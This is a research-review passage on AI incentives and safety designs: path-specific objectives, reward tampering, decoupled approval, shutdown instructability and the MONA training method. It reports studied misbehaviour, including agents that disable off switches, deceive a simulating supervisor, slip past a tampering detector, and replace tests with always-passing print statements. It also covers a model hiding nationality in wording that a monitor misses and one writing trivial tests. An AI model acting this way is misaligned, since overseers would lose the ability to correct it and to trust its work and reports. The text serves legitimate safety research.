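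A path-specific objective can also block influence that designers would welcome. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested this kind of objective in two small games. In the first, a defender who is strong 90% of the time decides whether to stand its ground or retreat, and an opponent who sees only this choice decides whether to attack. An ordinary agent playing the defender learns to bluff by standing its ground even when weak. When the researchers removed the path from its choice to the opponent's decision, the agent learned the honest policy of retreating when weak.

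In the second game, one player knows a number and sends a signal to another, who bets on it. The first player earns points only through the other's bet. Cutting the path between them removed the bluffing again, but it also removed every reason to send a useful signal, so the agent learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues got honest and useful signals from a different method, shielding, which checks each new policy for deception and keeps the last safe one if the check fails. Their check covers every possible situation in the game, which would be impractical in a large environment, and shielding needs a safe policy to start from.

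### Influence without an incentive

A path-specific recommender can still do harm, as a small change to the numerical example shows. Suppose polarising posts are more appealing in themselves, so that the probability of a click is 0.5 + 0.3·O + 0.1·D. With opinion held at its moderate default, neutral posts score 0.5 and polarising posts 0.6. The optimal recommender therefore shows polarising posts and its users become polarised, even though the objective doesn't reward the change in their opinions. Farquhar and colleagues likewise note that the content a user finds most interesting may happen to be the content that would radicalise them.

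Carey's impact incentive covers such cases. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves it more than some chosen distance from the value it would have had under a baseline policy. The graphical criterion requires only that the decision have directed paths to both the variable and some utility. The variable needn't lie between the decision and the utility. In the path-specific recommender's real environment, posts still affect both opinions and the clicks that the objective counts, so the diagram permits an impact incentive on opinion.

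Designers who want to limit impact can subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the variable and its baseline. In the modified example, a penalty of 0.5 for polarising a user would reduce the real score of polarising posts from 0.9 to 0.4, below the 0.5 for neutral ones. Carey points out that the penalty also restores a path from opinion to the utility. The recommender now has a control incentive on opinion, because it gains from keeping opinion near the baseline.

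Whether that is desirable depends on what the designers are worried about. If political campaigners are using the platform to radicalise people, the designers may want a recommender that works against the campaigners. For that case, Carey recommends an impact penalty. If users are discovering new interests, a penalty would give the recommender an incentive to hold them back, whereas a path-specific objective would not.

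Choosing a path-specific objective therefore depends on evidence that the delicate state is stable. One example of ordinary behaviour that does harm is enough to show that it isn't. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove stability in general, and describe it as an empirical question and a matter of degree. They think it is most plausible for things that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures. Carey considers stability an open question for all his examples, including user opinions.

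### When another variable stands in for the delicate one

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, raise a further difficulty with how a system learns to predict its score with the delicate state held fixed. They imagine a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons. A longsword and a flashy, more expensive mace are equally good, and new players know it. If the game matches a new player against a skilled opponent who uses the mace, the player loses, concludes that the mace is better, and buys one. To prevent this trick, the designers have the matching system maximise the purchases players would make if their ranking of the weapons had not changed.

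Losing to the mace also teaches the player something about how to fight with one. In the system's data, players who have seen the mace in use always have both the inflated ranking and the new skill. The system never observes a player with the skill and the original ranking, which is the case it has to predict. A model that attributes mace purchases to the ranking therefore fits the data as well as one that attributes them to the skill. If the system learns the first model, restoring the original ranking removes the predicted sale and the method works. If it learns the second, the predicted sale remains after the ranking is restored, and the system keeps matching new players against the mace.

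More data may not help much. Armstrong and Gorman suggest that the few players who combine the skill with the original ranking may be unusual. One might be an artist who never thinks about which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose opponents for everyone based on how that artist behaves.

In a reply below the post, one of the researchers who developed the control incentive agreed that a system may influence a variable without an incentive to, especially when the variable is correlated with the score. They had added the word "instrumental" to the concept's name to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was worse than a side effect, because the system could learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

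The objection concerns how designers estimate the objective. Proposition 1 still holds for the true value of U(a, Z(ā)), but the matching system has learned a wrong estimate of it. The designers could try to distinguish the two explanations with an experiment, such as showing some players the weapons' real win rates after the match and recording what they buy. Koen Holtman, who has designed similar counterfactual objectives, proposes in the same discussion to treat the player's skill as delicate too. But each additional variable treated as delicate removes another means of increasing sales, and Holtman remarks that choosing opponents at random would achieve the same result more simply.

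Holtman also gives an example in which the method works as intended. A recommender chooses a sequence of five posts, and the user sees each one only after clicking on the one before. Users click on a cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who does so becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore produce 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts about 0.97. The path-specific recommender calculates expected clicks with opinions held at their original values, which gives about 0.66 for the panda sequence, so it shows cats.

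He doubts, though, that a real platform could estimate a user's original opinions from that user's clicks alone. The platform would have to pool data from many users, and then could not easily separate what people thought before they saw the recommended posts from what they thought afterwards. Learning from only one post per user would avoid this problem but discard most of the training data.

### Effects that experiments cannot measure

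For a single decision, the designers need to know what opinions users would hold under the default posts, and how often users with each opinion click on each kind of post. In principle, two sets of experiments could measure these, as long as experimenters can set opinions independently of posts and no hidden factor affects both opinions and clicks.

With several decisions in a row, even perfect experiments are usually not enough. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, explain why with a medical example. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect the patient's survival. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received the antibiotics they would have received without AZT. Pneumonia would then have to affect survival directly as it does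 when a patient takes AZT, but affect the prescription as it would if the same patient did not take AZT.

Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, because the path-specific effect treats it as having one value along one path and a different value along another. They prove that experiments cannot determine the path-specific effect if the diagram contains a recanting witness, but can if it contains none and no hidden factor affects more than one variable.

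The two models in their proof, like the two models of watered lawns, predict the same result for every possible experiment but different effects of treatment on individual patients. Researchers could tell the models apart only by seeing the same patient both treated and untreated, which no experiment allows, as Shpitser and Pearl point out in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012).

This problem arises as soon as the recommender makes a second recommendation. Today's posts affect how often the user returns, and the designers allow the recommender to gain clicks that way. But frequent visits also expose the user to more posts, which change the user's opinions, and the designers have cut that path. The number of visits therefore has to take its real value when it affects clicks and its default value when it affects opinions.

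This is easy in a simulation. The programmer can record the random numbers from one run, run the program again with the default action, and copy the resulting opinions into the first run. Outside a simulation, the designers need assumptions that experiments can't fully check. Carey cites work by Carroll and colleagues (2022) that infers a user's hidden preferences from gradual changes in behaviour over many interactions, under assumptions he considers natural. Farquhar and colleagues add that milder assumptions may sometimes give upper and lower bounds on the effect. Their approximations remove the incentive even when the estimates are inaccurate, because the filled-in values still don't depend on the action. But an inaccurate estimate can lead the system to choose actions suited to opinions that users would never have held.

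Impact penalties raise the same problem if they compare each user's opinions with what that user would otherwise have believed. Carey notes that a penalty can avoid this by comparing whole distributions of opinions, which requires only two groups of users, one with the recommender and one with the baseline. But such a penalty would miss changes that leave the distribution the same, such as the recommender turning half the conservatives into liberals and an equal number of liberals into conservatives.

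Experiments usually cannot sample counterfactuals directly, but more recent work has found exceptions. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, investigate which counterfactual distributions researchers can sample this way. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, apply the idea to choosing actions in systems where different mechanisms can receive different versions of the same input. A company could do this with parts of its own software, for example by sending a user's real record to the program that selects posts and an altered copy to the program that selects advertisements. But it has no comparable way to let a user's extra visits affect clicks without also affecting the user's opinions.

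## When does the analysis predict reward tampering or resistance to correction?

A reinforcement learning system's reward depends on sensors, a program that turns their readings into a number, and often people who revise the program. A capable enough system could raise its reward by interfering with any of these instead of doing its task. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) drew the main proposals for preventing this as causal influence diagrams and worked out which path each one removes. Between 2020 and 2023, Everitt and various co-authors tested one such proposal, examined how learning algorithms respond to human overrides, and defined the conditions for a person to stay in control of an off switch. Their experiments used simple simulated worlds, and comparable tests on language models came later.

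### Tampering with the reward function

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, or with the feedback that trains it, from tampering with the information the function receives. A self-driving car could do the first by rewriting the code that scores its journeys, and the second by exploiting a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived.

One example of tampering with the reward function uses a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by setting both to +1 and collecting both rocks and diamonds. In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through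 the next reward function to later rewards.

In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy that Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation. If R(S; Θ) is the reward that function Θ assigns to state S, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), where Θ_t is the function in place at time t. A current-reward agent choosing at time k instead maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). It evaluates all future states with its current function, so changing the function later does not directly increase the sum.

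A longer path remains, because tomorrow's reward function will determine tomorrow's actions. An agent that plans for this has a reason to protect its current reward function from everyone, including the user. On the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The designers can cut this path too by having the agent plan as if its current reward function would determine all its later actions. The agent then gains nothing by avoiding the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds. For the same reason, it has no incentive to protect its reward function from accidents.

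The proof that this agent has no incentive to influence its reward function requires that the function affect the world only through the agent's actions and that the reward depend only on the state of the world. The first condition fails if other parties can read the function, since the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

Other designs let the agent plan for corrections without resisting them. In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the user's intended reward function, which it treats as a hidden fact that no action can change. The user's feedback is only evidence about that fact. In the counterfactual version, the agent maximises the reward function that the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In both cases, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This can still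 be dangerous, because the agent might forcefully interrogate the user. Direct learning also depends on the designers' assumptions about how feedback reflects the user's wishes. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

### Tampering with the inputs

None of these designs stops an agent from feeding its reward function false observations. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The reward function counts the diamonds in view, so the agent gets the most reward by covering its view with fakes and walking to the goal area. The causal path runs from the action to how the camera relates to the world, then to the observation, and then to the reward.

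One remedy is to base the reward on the full history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, rewarding the agent only for following that policy gives it no incentive to use fakes. Everitt and colleagues admit that programming the policy directly would usually be easier.

The other remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its own camera can know that the diamond is fake. The agent might gain by interfering with the model that produces its beliefs, but the designers can remove that incentive as before, by having the agent plan as if its current model will stay in use. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, even though they may be the internal state of a neural network. If it misinterprets some states, the agent can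 gain reward by getting into them.

All these conclusions follow from the objective and the diagram alone, so they don't show that any particular training algorithm would produce such an agent.

### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) built algorithms that they could train and test. A supervisor scores each action for its desirability, including its long-term consequences, so the agent only needs to maximise immediate approval. This removes the incentive to set up later opportunities for tampering, but an action could still corrupt its own score.

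To prevent this, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, k. Training then makes k more or less likely according to the score. Suppose that tampering adds an amount c to the score, and that c depends on the state s′ that follows a but not on which action the agent asked about. With δ(s, k) for the supervisor's true approval of k in state s, the average update is

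E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇log π(k|s)]

The term ∇log π(k|s) is the change in the network's parameters that would make k more likely. Raising one action's probability lowers the others, so this term averages to zero over the policy's own choices and the corruption drops out. The two expectations in the last term separate only because the agent drew a and k independently.

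The test was a three-dimensional game in which an agent collected apples. Small apples were worth 1 point, and a large one, worth 10, sat behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks in the game world, so the agent could change its score by moving them. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

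| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning on approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning on decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient on decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a reward the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

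The last row gives a baseline for accidental collisions with the blocks, and the decoupled policy gradient matches it. Much of the improvement already appeared with ordinary approval, before decoupling. Agents trained on ordinary approval tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them. Some of that gain may come from better feedback, because the approval scores came from a network that had already learned the game from secure rewards. The comparison between ordinary and decoupled approval is cleaner, although it is based on two training runs per method.

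The detector penalised tampering and ended the episode when it fired. It caught every episode with tampering by a separate agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time.

The result for decoupled Q-learning depends on a correction that can't be inferred from the reward. The algorithm makes larger updates for actions it rarely asks about. Uesato and colleagues removed this correction in a toy problem where the desired action had a true approval of 1, and tampering had a true approval of 0 but added 10 to the observed score. Whenever the current policy favoured tampering, the agent was more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering. Inflated scores therefore tended to coincide with questions about tampering, although the questions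 didn't cause the inflation. With the correction, the agent favoured the desired action on more than 80% of steps in 98 of 100 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction, and in none without decoupling.

Because the feedback was the same with and without the correction, Uesato and colleagues concluded that analysts have to study the learning process rather than assume that it maximises a known utility. Their guarantee also fails if an action can raise the score specifically for questions about that action, which they expect to happen in many real settings.

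### Which algorithms adapt to overrides?

A supervisor may replace a dangerous action with a safe one during training. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, asked whether the agent would learn to work around such overrides. They defined a modified-action decision process, which adds one function to the usual states, actions and rewards:

P_A(a | π, s)

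This is the probability that action a actually occurs in state s when the agent follows policy π. Without overrides, it equals π(a|s). The function can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who inspects or simulates the agent before letting it act.

Three of the algorithms they studied keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow from action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate for the action that actually occurred towards

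reward + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. The algorithms differ only in how they choose a′:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate.
- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the agent's policy.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that really happens next, after any override.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa calculate future reward as if the agent's later choices will always be carried out, so overrides never affect their estimates. Langlois and Everitt prove that both converge to the policy that would be best if nobody intervened, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa lowers its estimates for actions that lead to reward-reducing overrides. It learns to avoid situations where those overrides happen, but once in one it chooses as if its immediate action will be carried out. Evolution strategies try out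 whole policies and favour those that receive the most reward, so they can adapt to overrides in any way that increases reward.

The researchers tested all four on three small tasks. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent in a corridor unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions become random. In the third, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw earns one more point in either case. Before the real task, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the agent would cheat in simulation, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent loses 3 points.

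| Algorithm | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? | Simulated and real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, would cheat in both, and gets caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and cheats there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves honestly in simulation and cheats in reality |

Evolution strategies earned the most reward in the third task by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. The whisky task shows a drawback of ignoring overrides, since algorithms that do so also ignore damage to themselves. Designers can sometimes avoid this by recording the agent's intended action and treating the whisky's effect on its movements as part of the environment.

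All four algorithms trained on the same rewards in the same environments, so no one could have predicted from the objective alone which would disable the switch. For each algorithm, Langlois and Everitt draw a diagram of the problem that its learning rule solves in the long run. The diagram for Q-learning leaves out the overrides, although the real environment contains them. Basing the diagram on the learning rule is one way to decide what to count as an agent's utility, which was unclear when the analyst could draw Q-learning in two ways.

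They also tried REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, in a separate test where the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. They found that it behaved differently from the other four algorithms and left the explanation to future work. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, so the results for Q-learning may not apply to those models.

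### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines safe shutdown by a system's behavior, regardless of the objective or algorithm that produced it. Its example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The chatbot might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new window when the user does ask. In the paper's model, the system acts, the human either requests shutdown (H = 0) or doesn't, and the system responds. S = 0 means that the system and any other agents it has created shut down. The human then receives utility U, where zero is neutral.

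The system is obedient if it is certain to shut down on request:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

Here "do" marks an intervention, so the condition covers requests that the human would never actually make. The human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever they would expect it, given what they know, to be better than letting the system continue. The system must ensure that the human is vigilant, for instance by not deceiving them. The system is cautious if shutting it down would leave the human no worse off than neutral on average (E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0). Without this condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

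Carey and Everitt call a policy that meets all three conditions shutdown instructable, and prove that it gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. If the human's information favours shutdown, vigilance means they request it and obedience means the system shuts down. Otherwise, they can expect to do at least as well by letting the system continue. On average, the human therefore does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

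Obedience and vigilance also protect people whose values change. The two conditions hold exactly when the human would do at least as well as under shutdown after any change in values and behaviour that leaves the human vigilant. A chatbot can benefit its user without offering this protection, for example by manipulating the user's request, working out what they really want, and doing the opposite of what they ask. If the user comes to care only about being obeyed, expected utility falls to −1. Even a shutdown-instructable system may manipulate people in other ways. For example, it could cure cancer and also manipulate its user into giving it more computing power.

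Designers still need a training objective that produces such a policy. Carey and Everitt examine four:

- Utility indifference pays the agent compensation if the human requests shutdown, so it gains nothing by preventing the request. But the agent plans as if no request will come, and may create other agents that nobody can shut down.
- Causal indifference is a path-specific objective that cuts the path from the agent's first action to the request. It has the agent prepare for both possible instructions, which gives it a reason not to create such agents.
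- Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has the agent learn the human's preferences and act on them. Its link to shutdown instructability requires strong assumptions about what the agent knows and how the human gives instructions.
- Constrained optimisation maximises reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution, and so succeeds by definition whenever a suitable policy exists.

Both indifference methods remove the control incentive on the shutdown request, but they produce a suitable policy only if an indifferent agent also leaves the human vigilant. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, the agent's ordinary reward happens to be higher when it manipulates the human, who then sometimes fails to request a shutdown they want. The agent obeys every request it receives, but the human's expected utility is still −1/4.

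In the counterexample for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an operator prefers one of three actions. The agent may manipulate the operator's report and then decode it using its beliefs about how manipulation changes reports. If those beliefs are wrong, expected utility is −2/3, compared with 2/3 for an agent that leaves the operator alone and follows the report.

Constrained optimisation has a different problem. Checking vigilance and caution exactly requires the human's true utility function, and designers who had that could train the system to maximise it instead. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human or penalising irreversible effects, but leave open whether these would be good enough.

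Later work has found more obstacles to making agents accept correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers environments in which, among other things, an agent can permanently replace its later rewards with a very high constant. It proves that no single reward, summed over time, can meet all five conditions that Soares and colleagues set in 2015 for a corrigible agent (one that accepts correction). *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that even an agent with the right goals may resist shutdown if it has private information.

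*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for an agent that predicts how much reward it would earn by rejecting shutdown. The agent receives that amount whether or not it accepts shutdown, plus a bonus if it does. In one gridworld test, it accepted shutdown 89% of the time, compared with 9% for an agent trained with a large reward for shutting down.

### Tests on language models

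Africa and Ting (2025) ran the closest language-model counterpart to the decoupling experiments in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*. They used REINFORCE to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries. The models then graded their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the reward was an external score and the grade had no effect.

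When Llama's self-grade was its reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed near 0.05. With external rewards, the external score was about 0.20. Self-grades for summaries exceeded external scores by about 0.92 when the self-grades determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Decoupling self-grades from the reward therefore removed part of the inflation, but the models still overrated their summaries when they weren't rewarded for it. Tampering was unusually easy in this set-up because a model only had to write down a high number.

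*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies a case closer to literal tampering with a reward function. During reinforcement learning, the researchers let a language model edit the program that tested its code. The model learned to replace the tests with print statements that always passed. The researchers describe this setup as a controlled testbed and note that developers could more simply withhold edit access.

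Evidence on shutdown is harder to connect to a training incentive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who told models partway through a series of questions that asking for the next one would run a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Some leading models resisted in some situations, but according to the review, most of the results for another twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. In Carey and Everitt's terms, the experiments test obedience, but not vigilance or caution. They also compare finished models without varying their training, so they can't show whether a reward for staying on caused the resistance.

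## Does removing an incentive change what a language model learns?

Training the same model twice and changing only the incentive can show whether that incentive shapes behaviour. Sebastian Farquhar, first author of the paper on path-specific objectives, and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *MONA*. They gave a language model two-step tasks in which the first step could make it easier to score well on the second without doing the task properly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a high reward on the second step also reinforces whatever the model did on the first. In the alternative, each reward reinforces only the step it was given for. The rewards were the same, but only the model trained in the ordinary way learned to cheat.

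The team calls the alternative myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. They proved that it removes certain control incentives, then tested it on a language model.

### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward but that the designers would reject if they understood it. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action is enough to earn the high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear because they rate agreement highly. In multi-step reward hacking, the high total reward depends on at least two steps, none of which would have been enough alone. A step ends when the system receives a reward or a response it can react to.

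Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward. This works only if someone can recognise the behaviour as bad, which is harder for long strategies. Early steps can undermine the checks on later ones, or lead to situations no person has seen before. The team gives the example of AlphaGo, whose 37th move in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Winning is well defined in Go, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good one. When the reward might be wrong, an overseer can't tell whether a baffling strategy is brilliant or exploits the error. The team designed MONA to keep training from finding such strategies, so that nobody has to detect them.

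### The two objectives

In state s_i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ·r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + … + γ^(T−i)·r(s_T, a_T)]

where r is the reward, T is the last step and γ discounts later rewards. Because of the second term, an action that earns nothing now still gets credit if it leads to high rewards later. MONA drops that term and maximises

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

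Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, and can take a long time to make the forecast, but the forecast must not use what actually happens after the action. To train with this reward, the programmer cuts each recorded episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs the usual training algorithm on the separate steps.

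The system can still carry out long plans. It learns them because the overseer approves of each step, whereas an ordinary system can also learn a plan because it happened to lead to high reward.

### What the theorem states

In the causal influence diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, an arrow runs from the action a_i to the state it produces, labeled s_i, and a chain of arrows continues through the later states to s_T. Each state has an arrow to its own reward, and every reward is a utility node. The MONA diagram has the same chain of states, but its only utility nodes are the immediate reward and the approval for the present step, both with arrows from s_i. The later rewards remain as ordinary nodes with no path to a utility node.

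Theorem 3.1 compares the two agents when they take action a_i:

- The ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state from s_i to s_T and every reward from r_i to r_T.
- The MONA agent has a control incentive on s_i and on the immediate reward and approval for that step, but on no later state or reward.

The proof applies the graphical criterion for control incentives. In the ordinary diagram, a path runs from the action through each later state to that state's reward. In the MONA diagram, no path leads from any later state to a utility. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, so the theorem's claim that an agent "has" an incentive strictly means that it may have one.

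The theorem treats each action separately, but in the experiments one network took both steps, so training on the second step also changed the network that took the first. The diagram has no arrow for this, and only an experiment could show whether it mattered.

### Writing tests for one's own code

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem in plain English, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. A fixed copy of the model scored each test on whether its input was valid and its expected answer correct, but not on how well the tests covered the problem. The code's score was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The test score counted a tenth as much as the code score.

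As an invented example, suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the model's code passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty and any discount, ordinary training gives thorough tests a reward of 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79 and trivial tests 0.09 + 1 = 1.09. Under MONA, both get 0.09, which removes the incentive to write trivial tests. Since the overseer ignores coverage, any thoroughness has to come from the model's existing habits rather than from the reward.

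The team built a set of 1,149 problems, with 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. They used separate high-quality tests to measure how well the code really worked. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the team left room for improvement by prompting it to act as a "bad programmer" and write incorrect solutions. They acknowledge that this prompt probably had subtle effects on what the model explored and learned.

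Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher scores than MONA on the model's own tests and lower scores on the separate ones. Sample outputs already differed after 300 to 400 training steps. Both models were writing better code by then, but for a problem about capitalising the words in a sentence, the ordinary model tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences.

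By about 500 steps, the ordinary model was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and its solution returned the input unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. Later, the ordinary model settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

### Loan decisions

The second task involved invented loan applications. The model summarised the facts relevant to a decision, then, shown only that summary, accepted or rejected the application. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash monitored the summaries and penalised any direct or indirect reference to the applicant's nationality.

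The team constructed the data so that nationality would be useful. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30% of these labels at random. They then gave every applicant labelled "accept" one nationality and every applicant labelled "reject" another. A model that used only income and expenses would therefore be right 70% of the time, while one that used nationality could always be right. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

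In five runs of each method, MONA scored about 0.4 and ordinary training scored well above that. Yet the monitor's average penalties were below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1 for both methods. The ordinarily trained model had learned to convey nationality indirectly, through wording that the monitor did not flag. It did much the same in a run where the team had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward.

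To test whether nationality was causing the decisions, the team changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. This is better evidence of causation than the high score alone.

The team also tested whether the hack needed two steps by giving the trained model's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and comparing the two models' decisions. Early in ordinary training, the untrained copy did nearly as well, so the trained model was relying on how any copy of Gemini would read the summary. Later, the trained model did considerably better because it had learned both to write the hints and to read them. The team describes the early strategy as closer to a single-step hack. MONA prevented this strategy too, because the reward for a summary did not depend on the decision that followed, whichever model made it.

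### Blocking the camera

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a four-by-four grid. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to deliver one box. The hack is to block the camera's view with a box, then push both boxes into the hole.

Here the team could vary how many steps ahead the agent planned. They took the approval from a policy that already did the task properly, sometimes adding random noise to imitate a poor overseer. With accurate approval, an agent that planned one step ahead delivered a single box, and agents with longer horizons increasingly blocked the camera. With noisier approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even when the noise was large, agents with some intermediate horizon performed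 well without hacking. Agents given no approval also needed a longer horizon, but they hacked less than agents given very noisy approval.

In another version, the agent had to use up to three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the further ahead the agent could plan without finding it. Designers can't use this result to pick a safe planning horizon, because they won't know how many steps an undiscovered hack needs.

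Horizons between one step and the whole task are also harder to analyse. Rewards beyond the horizon don't count directly, but they shape the agent's later actions, and those actions affect the rewards that do count. In the team's example, planning one step ahead earns a total of 91 and planning two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can also set up a long hack by accident if the first steps happen to look good for other reasons. The team therefore could not prove that a shorter horizon rules out any particular class of hacks, even with perfect optimisation.

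### Incentives and exploration

A model learns a hack only if it tries the hack during training and training then reinforces it, so MONA might have worked by keeping the models from trying one. In the programming task, the team confirmed that both models had tried multi-step hacks. In Camera Dropbox, they started MONA training from a neural network that always blocked the camera. In all three runs, the network unlearned the hack and switched to delivering one box, in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This result is the most direct evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces as well as what the agent explores.

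Training doesn't always find a strategy that it would reward, so an incentive in a diagram doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to act on it. In early versions of the programming task, the model rarely tried to hack, and it learned to behave well under both methods.

The team saw something similar in an auction task that they left out of the main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, each with a private limit on what it could pay. Each agent had the higher limit in exactly half the auctions. The agents had an incentive to collude, because they would have earned the most by taking turns to win at a very low price, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them this. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including telling each other their limits, and their rewards rose when they did. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits,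 just as they did under MONA. The team suspects that the complicated training set-up caused this.

### When approval depends on outcomes

The protection disappeared when the team based approval on what happened next. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, had the copy decide on the application, and used the resulting score as approval for the summary. Although training still optimized only one step ahead, the model soon learned to write summaries that led the fixed copy to use nationality without being told it.

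A diagram of this set-up shows why. A path now runs from the summary through the fixed copy's decision to the approval, so the criterion permits a control incentive on that decision. The model now gained by coordinating with the copy instead of with its own later step.

The team ranks ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer forms its approval | What the agent can gain from |
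|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Steps in plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Steps whose value the overseer can see, even in plans it could not devise |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor foresees will pay off but does not report as hacks |
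| Finishes the task itself, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | Steering the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Uses the final reward from the real task | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

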